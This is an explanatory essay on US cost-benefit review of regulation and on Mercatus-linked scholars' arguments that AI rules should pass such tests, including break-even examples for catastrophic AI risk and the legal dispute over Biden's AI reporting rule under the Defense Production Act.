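# The Mercatus Center and the case for cost-benefit analysis of AI rules

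## Cost-benefit review of US regulation and the scholars who want it for AI

Cost-benefit analysis compares everything a rule will probably cost society with everything society will probably gain from it, in money where possible. US presidents since Ronald Reagan have required federal agencies to make some such comparison before issuing their most consequential rules. Scholars at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University in Virginia, have studied that requirement for decades. They want governments to do the same for artificial intelligence, imposing a rule only after showing that it will do more good than harm. Allies at other think tanks, above all the former Mercatus scholar Adam Thierer, argue much the same.

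Critics of an AI rule may object that it lacks legal authority, that nobody has measured its costs, or that its costs exceed its benefits. None of these objections implies another. An agency can overstep its authority by issuing a rule whose benefits exceed its costs, and a cost nobody has measured may be small.

### From draft rule to courtroom

The review system rests on presidential orders more than on statute. Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small White House office, in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork. It gained its larger role a few months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). In February 1981 Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required most agencies to send draft rules to the White House before publication, and his administration assigned OIRA to review them.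 The agency also had to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for each "major" rule, chiefly one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. In it, the agency states the problem, compares remedies and estimates the costs and benefits of each. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the framework and remains in force.

Joe Biden doubled the $100 million threshold in 2023, arguing that inflation had pushed minor rules over it, and Donald Trump restored the original figure in January 2025. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) welcomed the reversal. Both served at OIRA under George W. Bush, and they suspect that agencies do too little analysis.

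Shrader and Mechanick (2026), in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, describe how an agency usually makes a rule. The agency drafts the rule and the impact analysis at the same time and sends both to OIRA, which has up to 90 days, with possible extensions, to review them and collect other departments' views. OIRA checks both the economics and whether the rule fits the president's policies. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, usually for at least 30 days, answers the comments, revises the rule, and sends it through OIRA again before issuing the final version. Public comments therefore come late in the process, and Shrader and Mechanick warn that sweeping changes are unlikely by then and may be legally impossible unless the agency starts again.

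Opponents can then sue. The executive orders bind agencies only as presidential directives, so challengers rely on statutes, mainly the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which judges set aside "arbitrary and capricious" rules. The act does not itself require an economic analysis, but courts have moved toward requiring agencies to weigh costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency with the power to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" must pay some attention to cost. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that fishing boats carry GPS trackers, both because the agency had exceeded its authority and because the slight benefits bore no rational relationship to the costs. Where a statute uses words like "appropriate", a poor balance of costs and benefits can therefore mean that the agency lacked the authority to issue the rule. Objections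 about cost and authority remain separate only where the statute is either silent or clear about weighing costs.

Scholars dispute how far this trend will go. Graham and Noe think *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, makes cost-benefit analysis a practical necessity. Shrader and Mechanick think the ruling changes little here, because it concerns questions of law and doesn't change how courts review agencies' factual findings and policy choices. Two trial courts in Texas have since struck down rules on the reasoning Graham and Noe favor, including a merger-notification rule that tripled the cost of filing. This is some evidence for Graham and Noe's view, though both courts are under the appeals court that decided the fishing-boat case.

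### The steps of an impact analysis

A cost-benefit analysis starts by identifying the problem a rule is meant to solve. Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to regulate only where the law requires it or where there is a compelling public need, such as a material failure of private markets. Pollution is the textbook market failure, because the factory and its customers gain from a sale while the neighbors bear part of the cost. Dudley (2025) emphasizes this step in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, argues that organized interests lobby for rules that suit them, and that an agency that has not named the underlying failure will find it hard to resist.

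A 2020 proposal from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), though unrelated to technology, illustrates the remaining steps. Under the proposal, the department's regulations would expire after ten years unless it had reviewed their effect on small businesses. The problem was a failure of government. A 1980 statute already required such reviews, but the department faced no penalty for skipping them. The Mercatus Center's *HHS's Innovative New Sunset Regulation*, a public comment supporting the proposal, works through the calculations.

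The analyst then chooses a baseline, the world without the rule, and measures every effect against it. This choice can determine the result before the analyst estimates any effects. The HHS proposal had real costs and benefits if HHS would otherwise have kept neglecting its reviews but, as the Mercatus comment concedes, almost none if HHS would have obeyed the 1980 statute anyway.

The agency must also compare alternatives, including doing nothing. HHS asked whether it should review a different set of regulations from those that burden small firms, and the comment recommended keeping the narrower focus. HHS expected to spend $10.1 million to $25.8 million over ten years, mostly on staff time. About three-quarters of that would fall in the first two years, while it cleared a backlog.

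The benefits were much harder to estimate, since a review might change almost any of the department's 18,000 regulations. The comment used break-even analysis, which calculates how large an uncertain benefit must be to cover the cost. With a departmental budget above $1 trillion, savings of 0.0025% would roughly pay for the rule even at the top of the cost range. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the reviews would find those savings. A fuller analysis would also give a range for the benefits and show which assumptions affect it most.

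Few real analyses meet even this standard. Graham and Noe cite a survey by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 major rules issued between 2010 and 2013, in which only two had fully quantified costs and benefits. An AI rule with unmeasured costs would not be unusual, as its defenders can fairly point out, but that is hardly a reason to be content with incomplete analyses.

### Three turns of Circular A-4

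The instructions for cost-benefit review are in Circular A-4, a guidance document that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent office, published in 2003. OMB replaced it with a revised version in November 2023 (OMB, 2023), but the Trump administration withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 text in February 2025.

The difference in discount rates is the most technical and may matter most. A discount rate converts future gains and losses into present values. Under the 2003 circular, agencies are expected to report results at both 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 revision used a single default of 2%. A benefit of $1 billion arriving in fifty years is worth about $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. High rates therefore weigh against rules that impose costs now to prevent harm much later. Graham and Noe report that most of OMB's own peer reviewers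 opposed relying on one rate, and they expect future versions to require several, though not necessarily 3% and 7%.

In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Mark Febrizio, Sarah Hay and Zhoudan Xie note that the revision also allowed agencies to give extra weight to effects on poorer people and recommended counting effects worldwide. Many academic economists supported the weighting because an extra dollar adds more to a poorer person's well-being, but several specialists in cost-benefit analysis opposed it. Dudley thought parts of the revision were "designed to steer analytical results" toward the Biden administration's preferences. Shrader and Mechanick fault the restored text for relying on data that ends in 2003 and omitting two decades of economics.

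A passage in the 2003 version that bears directly on AI sets a presumption against certain kinds of regulation, including controls on entry into a line of production and mandatory quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure would be enough. The 2023 revision had softened the presumption to a "note". Now that the 2003 text has been restored, an agency that wanted to license AI developers would face a heavier burden of proof, unless it could show that licensing was indispensable to health or safety.

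### Where review stops

Until 2025 the largest gap in the system was the independent agencies, commissions that Congress had set up at some distance from the president. Reagan and Clinton both left them out. Trump's Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register (2025) that February, brought them in. It covers the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation of banks but not its monetary policy. Insurance Journal (2025) counted at least 20 boards, commissions and other agencies under the order, and submissions began on April 21, 2025. One of these agencies is the Federal Communications Commission. In Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and 'Cumbersome'* (2025), former OIRA leaders said they expected review to delay its rules more than change them. A tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) shows that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission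 was still submitting both rules and guidance in June 2026.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will by the president, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. After the ruling, a commissioner who defied OIRA would risk being fired.

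The requirement for cost-benefit review does not cover acts of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effects on the federal budget, which are much narrower than its effects on society. Congress passed only 68 laws in 2025, while agencies issued 2,441 regulations, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), but a single statute can matter more than hundreds of routine rules. State legislatures are also exempt, because the executive orders that require review apply only to federal agencies. Most presidential orders are exempt too. A president can direct departments to act without any impact analysis, and the requirement applies only if a department then writes a significant rule to carry out the order. Much AI policy has come through these channels, including Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and many state bills.

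Some deregulation also escapes cost-benefit review. Congress can strike down a recent rule by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, and Graham and Noe point out that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role when it does. Congress and the president had used that power 42 times by February 2026, and Trump signed 38 of those resolutions. His Department of Energy also proposed rescinding 16 efficiency standards without any cost-benefit analysis, according to Shrader and Mechanick. People who work within the system also disagree about which rules it should cover. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, relays a proposal from two analysts at the Tax Law Center to exempt tax and transfer rules because they think OIRA's method gives little useful guidance on them.

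### The Mercatus Center and its alumni

Mercatus scholars work mainly through research papers, policy briefs and comments on proposed rules. The Center is based at a public university but relies on private donations, and foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch have been among its major donors. Its briefs carry a notice that the views in them are not official positions of the Center or the university, so each argument is its author's own, and two Mercatus authors may disagree.

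The Center's best-known contribution to the study of regulation is RegData, a dataset that measures the volume of federal rules by counting "restrictions", meaning every appearance of "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". It counted 1,033,847 restrictions for 2012, including 50,801 from HHS. The count is easy to produce and consistent across decades, and it shows that rules accumulate, but it doesn't measure their cost, since one "must" may oblige a firm to file a form and another to rebuild a plant.

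The HHS comment divides an estimated $4 trillion cost of federal regulation in 2012 by the number of restrictions to get $3.87 million each, and concludes that deleting three to seven restrictions would pay for the entire proposal. The comment calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is a generous one because it assumes that an HHS restriction costs as much as the average federal one and leaves out the benefits of the deleted restrictions. The comment also infers from the rule's official label, "economically significant", that the White House expected benefits above $90 million in at least one year. That does not follow, because the definition in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) also covers rules that would materially harm a sector of the economy, competition or jobs, whatever the dollar figure.

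Several of the people behind this work have left Mercatus. Thierer is now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, according to its *Weekend Interview*. He still campaigns there for "permissionless innovation", the principle that new technology should need no prior approval. Patrick McLaughlin, who led the development of RegData at Mercatus, is a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *The Regulatory State(s)*, a Hoover podcast episode from October 2026, he compares the spread of state AI laws to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. James Broughel, who wrote at Mercatus on the methods of regulatory analysis, moved to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group.

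Among the Mercatus authors who wrote specifically on AI, Dean Ball left in 2025 to advise the White House on AI policy, and Matthew Mittelsteadt went to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Ashley Mehra and Satya Marar also wrote on AI regulation for the Center. Thierer's publications at R Street and McLaughlin's at Hoover are the work of allies, not Mercatus publications, even when they repeat an argument their author first made at Mercatus.

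## The argument that AI rules should first be shown to do more good than harm

The case for cost-benefit tests of AI rules rests on a view about what governments should do by default when little is known about a new technology's effects. Adam Thierer has defended one such default, permissionless innovation, for more than a decade. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) defined it as the notion that people should generally be free to try out new technologies and business models. Under this default, innovation continues unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society, and society deals with any problems later.

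Thierer describes the precautionary principle as the opposite approach, under which governments restrict a technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Many advocates of precaution ask for less than that. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) calls the Wingspread Statement of 1998 the classic formulation of the principle. The statement recommends precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, but it does not demand proof of safety. The European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate, according to Winter and Bullock (2026) in *Radical Optionality*. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some British and American policymakers treat any precaution as Luddism.

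Thierer's position is also milder than the slogan "permissionless innovation" suggests. Thierer (2017), in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, grants that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and that neither camp has an agreed definition of harm. He adds that the difficulty of cost-benefit analysis is no excuse for skipping it. Both camps could therefore accept the test in principle, but they disagree about what to do when it gives no clear answer.

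### From lost innovation to the burden of proof

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulation prevents innovations that would have benefited people, and this cost is large although nobody sees it.
2. Precaution stops society from learning by trial and error.
3. Existing law already covers many of the harms that AI might do.
4. The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever wants a new rule.

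Thierer's main example of an unseen cost is the early internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. Nobody could tell what the restriction had cost until it ended and online commerce took off. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, applies the same idea to AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) gives a more recent example in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, its reply to a September 2025 White House request to identify rules that hinder AI. General Motors asked the federal road-safety agency in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. The agency took 15 months to seek public comment, and GM withdrew its request in 2020, before the agency had made a decision.

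Lost innovation is an unseen cost, so advocates can claim it is as large as they like. Those who would bear it are not always unrepresented, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and privately captured, so the companies that expect them have every reason to speak up. Thierer's side can answer that a start-up has no lobbyist if a rule deterred it from forming. ICLE proposes an innovation-impact assessment, for which the White House would revise Circular A-4 to make agencies writing AI rules document the effects on market entry, competition and the country's international position. Critics could then at least check the estimate. The internet and GM examples involve a prohibition and a wait for approval, so they reveal little about the cost of other kinds of rule, such as a duty to publish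 a safety plan.

Thierer defends trial and error by drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who observed that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act cannot act at all. Mistakes reveal flaws that nobody foresaw, and firms use them to make products cheaper and safer. Delay also harms people, and James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which regulation may have held up by as much as ten years. These arguments are persuasive for mistakes that a society can survive and correct, but not for a disaster so large that nobody gets a second trial. Broughel replies that precaution can make such a disaster likelier, because a pause that binds careful developers may give reckless ones the lead. That is possible, but like any forecast it needs evidence.

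ICLE supports the premise about existing law with enforcement cases. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do legal work. A tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. Neither case needed an AI statute, but both concerned conduct that was already illegal, and the agencies acted only after it had occurred. Winter and Bullock offer a counterexample in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. They argue that releasing an equally capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm. ICLE claims only that existing law reaches most AI harms, and could treat this as a gap for a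 narrow statute to fill. But a gap that allows significant harm matters more than a count of covered harms would suggest.

A burden of proof matters most where evidence is thin, because the side that carries it then loses. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't place that burden on either side, since an uncertain analyst makes the best estimate of costs and benefits and compares them. Thierer therefore needs further reasons to favor inaction. He argues that innovation matters more than anything else to long-term human well-being, and that rules outlive their usefulness. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the government had never updated 68% of federal regulations, but some of those may still be good rules. And even if new technologies have usually been beneficial, as Winter and Bullock also believe, an average is a weak guide to the rare technology that might not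 be.

### Five conditions for precaution

Thierer allows exceptions. In his interview with the R Street Institute, he said there are "higher grounds" for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Taken literally, this requires a harm to meet all five conditions, so an unlikely catastrophe would never qualify, however severe.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would weight the catastrophe by its probability. Suppose a harm of $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a rule that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year. If the rule cost $100 million a year, its benefits would be five times its costs, yet the harm would fail Thierer's test because 1% is not "highly probable". The five conditions also leave out what a restriction costs and whether it works, so a ban that did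 nothing to prevent a near-certain catastrophe could meet all five and still fail a cost-benefit test.

Thierer may not intend anything so strict. In his 2022 essay, he gives nearly the same list of conditions but joins them with "or", adds direct threats to life and limb, and applies the list only to "the most extreme precautionary controls". He thought that autonomous weapons already met the test and that some police profiling algorithms might. Profiling can do real and immediate damage, but it is hardly a catastrophe, so he cannot have required every condition there. He plainly does not think any one condition is enough either, since almost every tangible harm would then justify the harshest controls.

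The most sensible reading is that the conditions are weighed together, so that great severity can make up for low probability. But a regulator who weighs severity against probability is already doing a rough cost-benefit analysis, which again has to count the catastrophe with a 1% chance. On this reading, too, a mild rule such as a disclosure duty would not have to meet the five conditions at all.

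### A break-even example

Break-even analysis, which the Mercatus Center applied to the HHS reviews, also works for rare disasters. A hypothetical rule might cost $10 million a year and aim to prevent an AI accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Its expected benefits would exceed its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of the accident by more than 1 in 10,000, which is the cost divided by the damage.

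The size of the reduction depends on how likely the accident was to begin with and on how much of the risk the rule removes:

| Yearly chance without the rule | Share of the risk removed | Yearly value of the reduction | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | $20 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% | $5 million | No |

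Informed people could defend any of these rows, and they would learn only slowly from experience which one is right. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, a century would pass without one about 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the chance were 1 in 10,000. A hundred years without an accident would therefore do little to show which of the two estimates was right, and AI systems change too quickly for anyone to collect a hundred comparable years.

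The cost is also uncertain. If the rule deterred $1 billion a year of useful innovation, the threshold would rise about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100. The result therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured: the reduction in risk, which supporters stress, and the lost innovation, which opponents stress. The calculation is still useful because it shows what each side has to believe. Anyone who opposes the $10 million rule because of its cost must think either that it would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 10,000 or that its hidden costs far exceed the cost of compliance.

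### Broughel's tests and the Kyoto comparison

Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, is one of the most detailed versions of the argument. It responds to 2023 proposals for AI licenses, new agencies and a pause. Broughel derives four tests from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 text of Circular A-4, and he would apply them to Congress and international bodies as well as to agencies.

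Proponents of a rule must first present evidence of a severe or systemic market or government failure, a theory of its cause, and evidence for that theory. Broughel's example is a facial-recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. Having auditors correct each mistake would not prevent new ones. If the cause is unrepresentative training data, the remedy should address that data. Proponents must next define success in measurable terms and choose in advance the data and interim milestones they will use to judge it.

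Agencies must then compare real alternatives. For the safety of self-driving cars, Broughel lists nine, including no action, voluntary testing guidelines, liability laws, incident databases and mandatory tests before deployment. An agency that compared only kinds of mandatory test would miss most of these options. Finally, agencies must rank the alternatives, using cost-benefit analysis or one of two substitutes. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the cost of different ways of reaching an agreed goal, and risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a rule reduces with those it creates.

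Few proposals of the time satisfied him. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was based on the assumption that more computing power meant more danger, and he saw little evidence for that. He expected licensing to protect large companies from smaller rivals and open-source developers, and would consider it only if its advocates showed a clear path to success, offered flexibility to small firms and made repeal easy. He preferred voluntary commitments and government guidance, though he found many of these vague.

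Broughel borrows a framework for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, from a 1997 chapter by Fred Smith, who founded Broughel's institute. The chapter was about whether the United States should join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Smith asked a scientific question (is the threat real?), an economic one (how bad would it be?) and a political one (could any policy prevent it at a reasonable price?). Broughel asks the same questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match or surpass humans at a wide range of tasks. Broughel argues that a government should answer them before choosing between prevention through regulation and resilience, which relies on markets to make society rich enough to cope with whatever happens.

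Broughel considers eight scenarios. He finds resilience better in four and prevention unambiguously better in none, and concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting scenarios is a poor way to decide, since it ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. One existential scenario could outweigh the other seven. The Kyoto analogy can also support either side. Broughel points out that the United States stayed out of the treaty and still roughly met what would have been its target. He also acknowledges, though, that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, which he says was unclear at the time. A government that had treated that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing would have lost time.

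Broughel ends with a warning against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but if the reward is large enough, a naive expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet. Broughel argues that a remote chance of human extinction can similarly seem to justify any AI rule, whatever its cost. In such cases, he advises policymakers to look beyond the cost-benefit calculation and demand empirical proof that the problem exists and that the remedy would work.

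The worry is justified when a minuscule probability is joined to a limitless harm, but a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is not that small, and aviation engineers routinely guard against much rarer failures. It is also odd to require empirical proof of an unprecedented event, since the conclusive evidence would be the event itself. Broughel does accept strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He adds that spending heavily to reduce the risk of extinction may be legitimate where evidence cannot dispel the fear of it.

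### Catastrophe in the ledger

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, agree with Broughel that standard cost-benefit analysis works badly near the extremes, when the costs and benefits of AI rules are very uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential". Broughel falls back on a presumption of liberty in such cases, but Gibson and Tang argue that policymakers should err on the side of caution, while using break-even analysis and better qualitative reasoning and staying ready to revise a rule as evidence comes in. Neither default comes from cost-benefit analysis, so people who want AI rules to pass such a test ought to say which one they are adding to it.

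Another response is to keep cost-benefit analysis but change how agencies do it. When the Biden administration was revising Circular A-4, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, asked it to make agencies count catastrophic and existential threats even when they are very unlikely (*LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, 2023). They reasoned that people tend to underestimate rare disasters, especially distant ones. They also wanted a minimum time frame for every analysis, fuller guidance on irreversible outcomes, and a discount rate of zero where a rule affects irreversible harm, so that the harm would count the same whenever it came. Under their proposal, any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk would undergo full review.

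The Institute's request and ICLE's innovation-impact assessment would each have agencies count something they now tend to leave out. ICLE's proposal would add to the costs, and the Institute's would add to the benefits. There is a good case for adopting both, and adopting only one would bias the result. The Institute's request poses the harder measurement problem, because telling an agency to include a very unlikely catastrophe doesn't tell it what probability to use, and an official who could pick any small number could justify nearly any rule.

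### Waiting and preparing

ICLE and the Institute for Law & AI also use the concept of option value differently. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. ICLE cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which showed that making an irreversible decision under uncertainty gives up the chance to learn first. ICLE treats regulation as the irreversible step, because rules tend to persist. It recommends "strategic forbearance," which means enforcing existing law, watching what happens, and writing specific AI rules later, with expiry dates or compulsory reviews.

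ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to disclose the risks and obtain passengers' informed consent. ICLE credits this restraint with the growth of an industry that now has reusable rockets and lunar landers, though much of that industry carries no passengers. More importantly, the agency kept its power to license launches and protect the general public throughout, so the restraint covered only risks that the people aboard had accepted. The precedent therefore supports delaying AI rules on risks that informed users take on, but offers much less support for delaying rules on cyberattacks or pathogens.

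Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies to any decision that is hard to undo. They were writing about environmental preservation, where the irreversible step is usually building. A legislature can repeal a bad AI law, though slowly, but nobody can recall a powerful model's files once thousands of people have copied them. Whether a mistaken rule or a mistaken delay is harder to reverse varies by rule, so option value alone does not justify delaying a rule.

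Winter and Bullock share ICLE's dislike of early, detailed rules. But they argue that a government that simply waits may have no good options left, because hiring experts, securing sensitive data and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. They want governments to start on that now, through reporting and transparency requirements, audits, protection for whistleblowers and public testing of models. Some rules could take effect only if a specified danger appeared. They think these measures would hardly slow innovation and that the main cost would fall on taxpayers.

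That makes their proposal easier to defend than licensing, but it should still be subject to a cost-benefit test. They argue that almost any measure that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth the public money it costs, which comes close to the reasoning Broughel warns against. Their defense is that they assume transformative AI within ten years is a real possibility, not a remote one. Broughel also argues, against a proposed federal AI commission, that a body created to study regulation will look for reasons to regulate. ICLE wants rules to have expiry dates, which would be a sensible precaution for new institutions too.

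### What still counts as speculative

Thierer and Broughel often dismiss fears about advanced AI as hypothetical or speculative. Broughel wrote that concrete evidence of existential risk was scarce and that AGI was "still some way off". That label is less useful now that an AI model, the Claude Mythos Preview that Winter and Bullock cite, can find dangerous software flaws in bulk.

Finding flaws is far short of a catastrophe, and the episode offers some support for Broughel, who expected warning signs before any disaster and thought companies would have strong reasons to fix their own problems. But if the law would have allowed a careless release, the public's safety depended on the developer choosing to be careful, and a competitor might not. In break-even terms, someone who in 2023 put the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI accident below 1 in 10,000 now has reason to raise that estimate,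 though one model is too little evidence to say by how much.

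## The dispute over Biden's AI reporting rule and later federal proposals

Most of Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, instructed federal agencies about their own work. Section 4.2, however, told the Commerce Department to require reports from private companies that developed the most powerful AI models or owned computing clusters that could train them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. Critics at Mercatus and elsewhere mainly argued that the section misused the Act. They also said it would be costly, but offered much less evidence for that.

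### Who would report, and what

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI companies a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to report if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. Anyone who acquired or built a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second would also have to report. At that peak speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned a separate survey for models that learn mainly from biological sequences, for which Biden's executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower.

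Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would cover its training plans, its defenses against theft, and who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. They would also cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS could ask about other safety and security matters. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential.

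BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought that between zero and 15 companies, all "well-resourced", exceeded the thresholds. The notice does not put the cost in dollars or estimate the benefits. BIS classed the rule as significant under Executive Order 12866, so OIRA had to review it, but a rule with costs this low would not ordinarily need a full regulatory impact analysis. Critics could fairly say that nobody had measured the rule's full cost, though the review system hardly required such a measurement.

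Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the R Street Institute (2025) welcomed the move as a return to "pro-innovation policies". The rescission removed the instruction on which the rule was based. The rule was still a proposal that March.

### Mehra's reading of the Defense Production Act

The most detailed Mercatus argument against section 4.2 appeared the same month. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) starts from the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra gives the vague terms their ordinary meaning and concludes that the Act exists to ensure essential goods and services are available when they are needed for national defense. On this reading, a shortage that affects one region or industry would not qualify unless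 it had wider repercussions for defense.

She notes that Harry Truman used the Act to expand industry for the Korean War, Gerald Ford to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and both Trump and Biden to obtain medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress widened the definition several times, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mehra thinks presidents of both parties have also gone too far. Her examples include Trump's order to keep meat plants open in 2020 and Biden's use of the Act during the 2022 shortage of baby formula.

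Mehra argues that section 4.2 does not fit this history because it required information about a technology that was not in short supply, and because the order was based partly on fears of fraud, bias and lost jobs. She expects courts to look for a concrete link, or "nexus", between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it, so a general benefit to the country would not be enough. That test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order Bill Clinton issued under a procurement law.

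Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine against agencies, and Mehra says only that it is "not inconceivable" that courts would extend it to executive orders. On costs, she concedes that specific dollar amounts "are not readily available" but suggests that the burden may be economically significant, because companies would need compliance staff and might release products later. She uses these costs to show that the doctrine could apply and does not compare them with any benefits, so even a precise figure would not have made this part of the brief a cost-benefit analysis.

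Mehra thinks a lawful order would need a concrete link to national defense capabilities, a focus on specific and identifiable threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She thinks courts would probably let Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries. She also suggests that a president could make developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That work would almost certainly cost a developer more than answering a questionnaire, but she doesn't ask for a cost estimate. A president could use her conditions to judge which AI mandates the Act might allow, but not which are worth their cost.

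The brief is also more persuasive against the order's general language than against the rule that BIS wrote. The passage about fraud, bias and lost jobs comes from the order's opening section, which explains the whole document. The BIS notice instead argues that makers of military equipment increasingly depend on AI, so the government has to know whether the models are reliable, whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them, and whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. BIS at least tried to show the link Mehra asks for, though a court might still have found it too loose, since the rule would have covered companies with no defense contracts.

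### The House hearing and the replies

Several of Mehra's objections had already come up on March 21, 2024, at a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Thierer (2024) told the members that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by restraining production with a law meant to encourage it. He wanted Congress to write a national framework that relied on existing agencies and did not treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

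Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the most specific legal case. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the Act lets presidents spur production but not supervise an industry indefinitely, that it cannot replace legislation, and that no emergency existed. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute saw a turn toward precaution and added that even people who liked the policy should worry about a president taking over Congress's role (Huddleston 2024). She also said that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, whereas the rule BIS proposed six months later would have required only test results. None of the three objections to using the Act included an estimate of what the reports would cost.

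The best reply is the text of the Act. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Bullock (2024) defended the rule on this basis in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. He argued that nothing in the section limits such studies to emergencies or to a single survey. Presidents of both parties had long used the Act for purposes far removed from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during its energy crisis of 2000–2001. BIS had already studied the AI industry under the Act in 1994.

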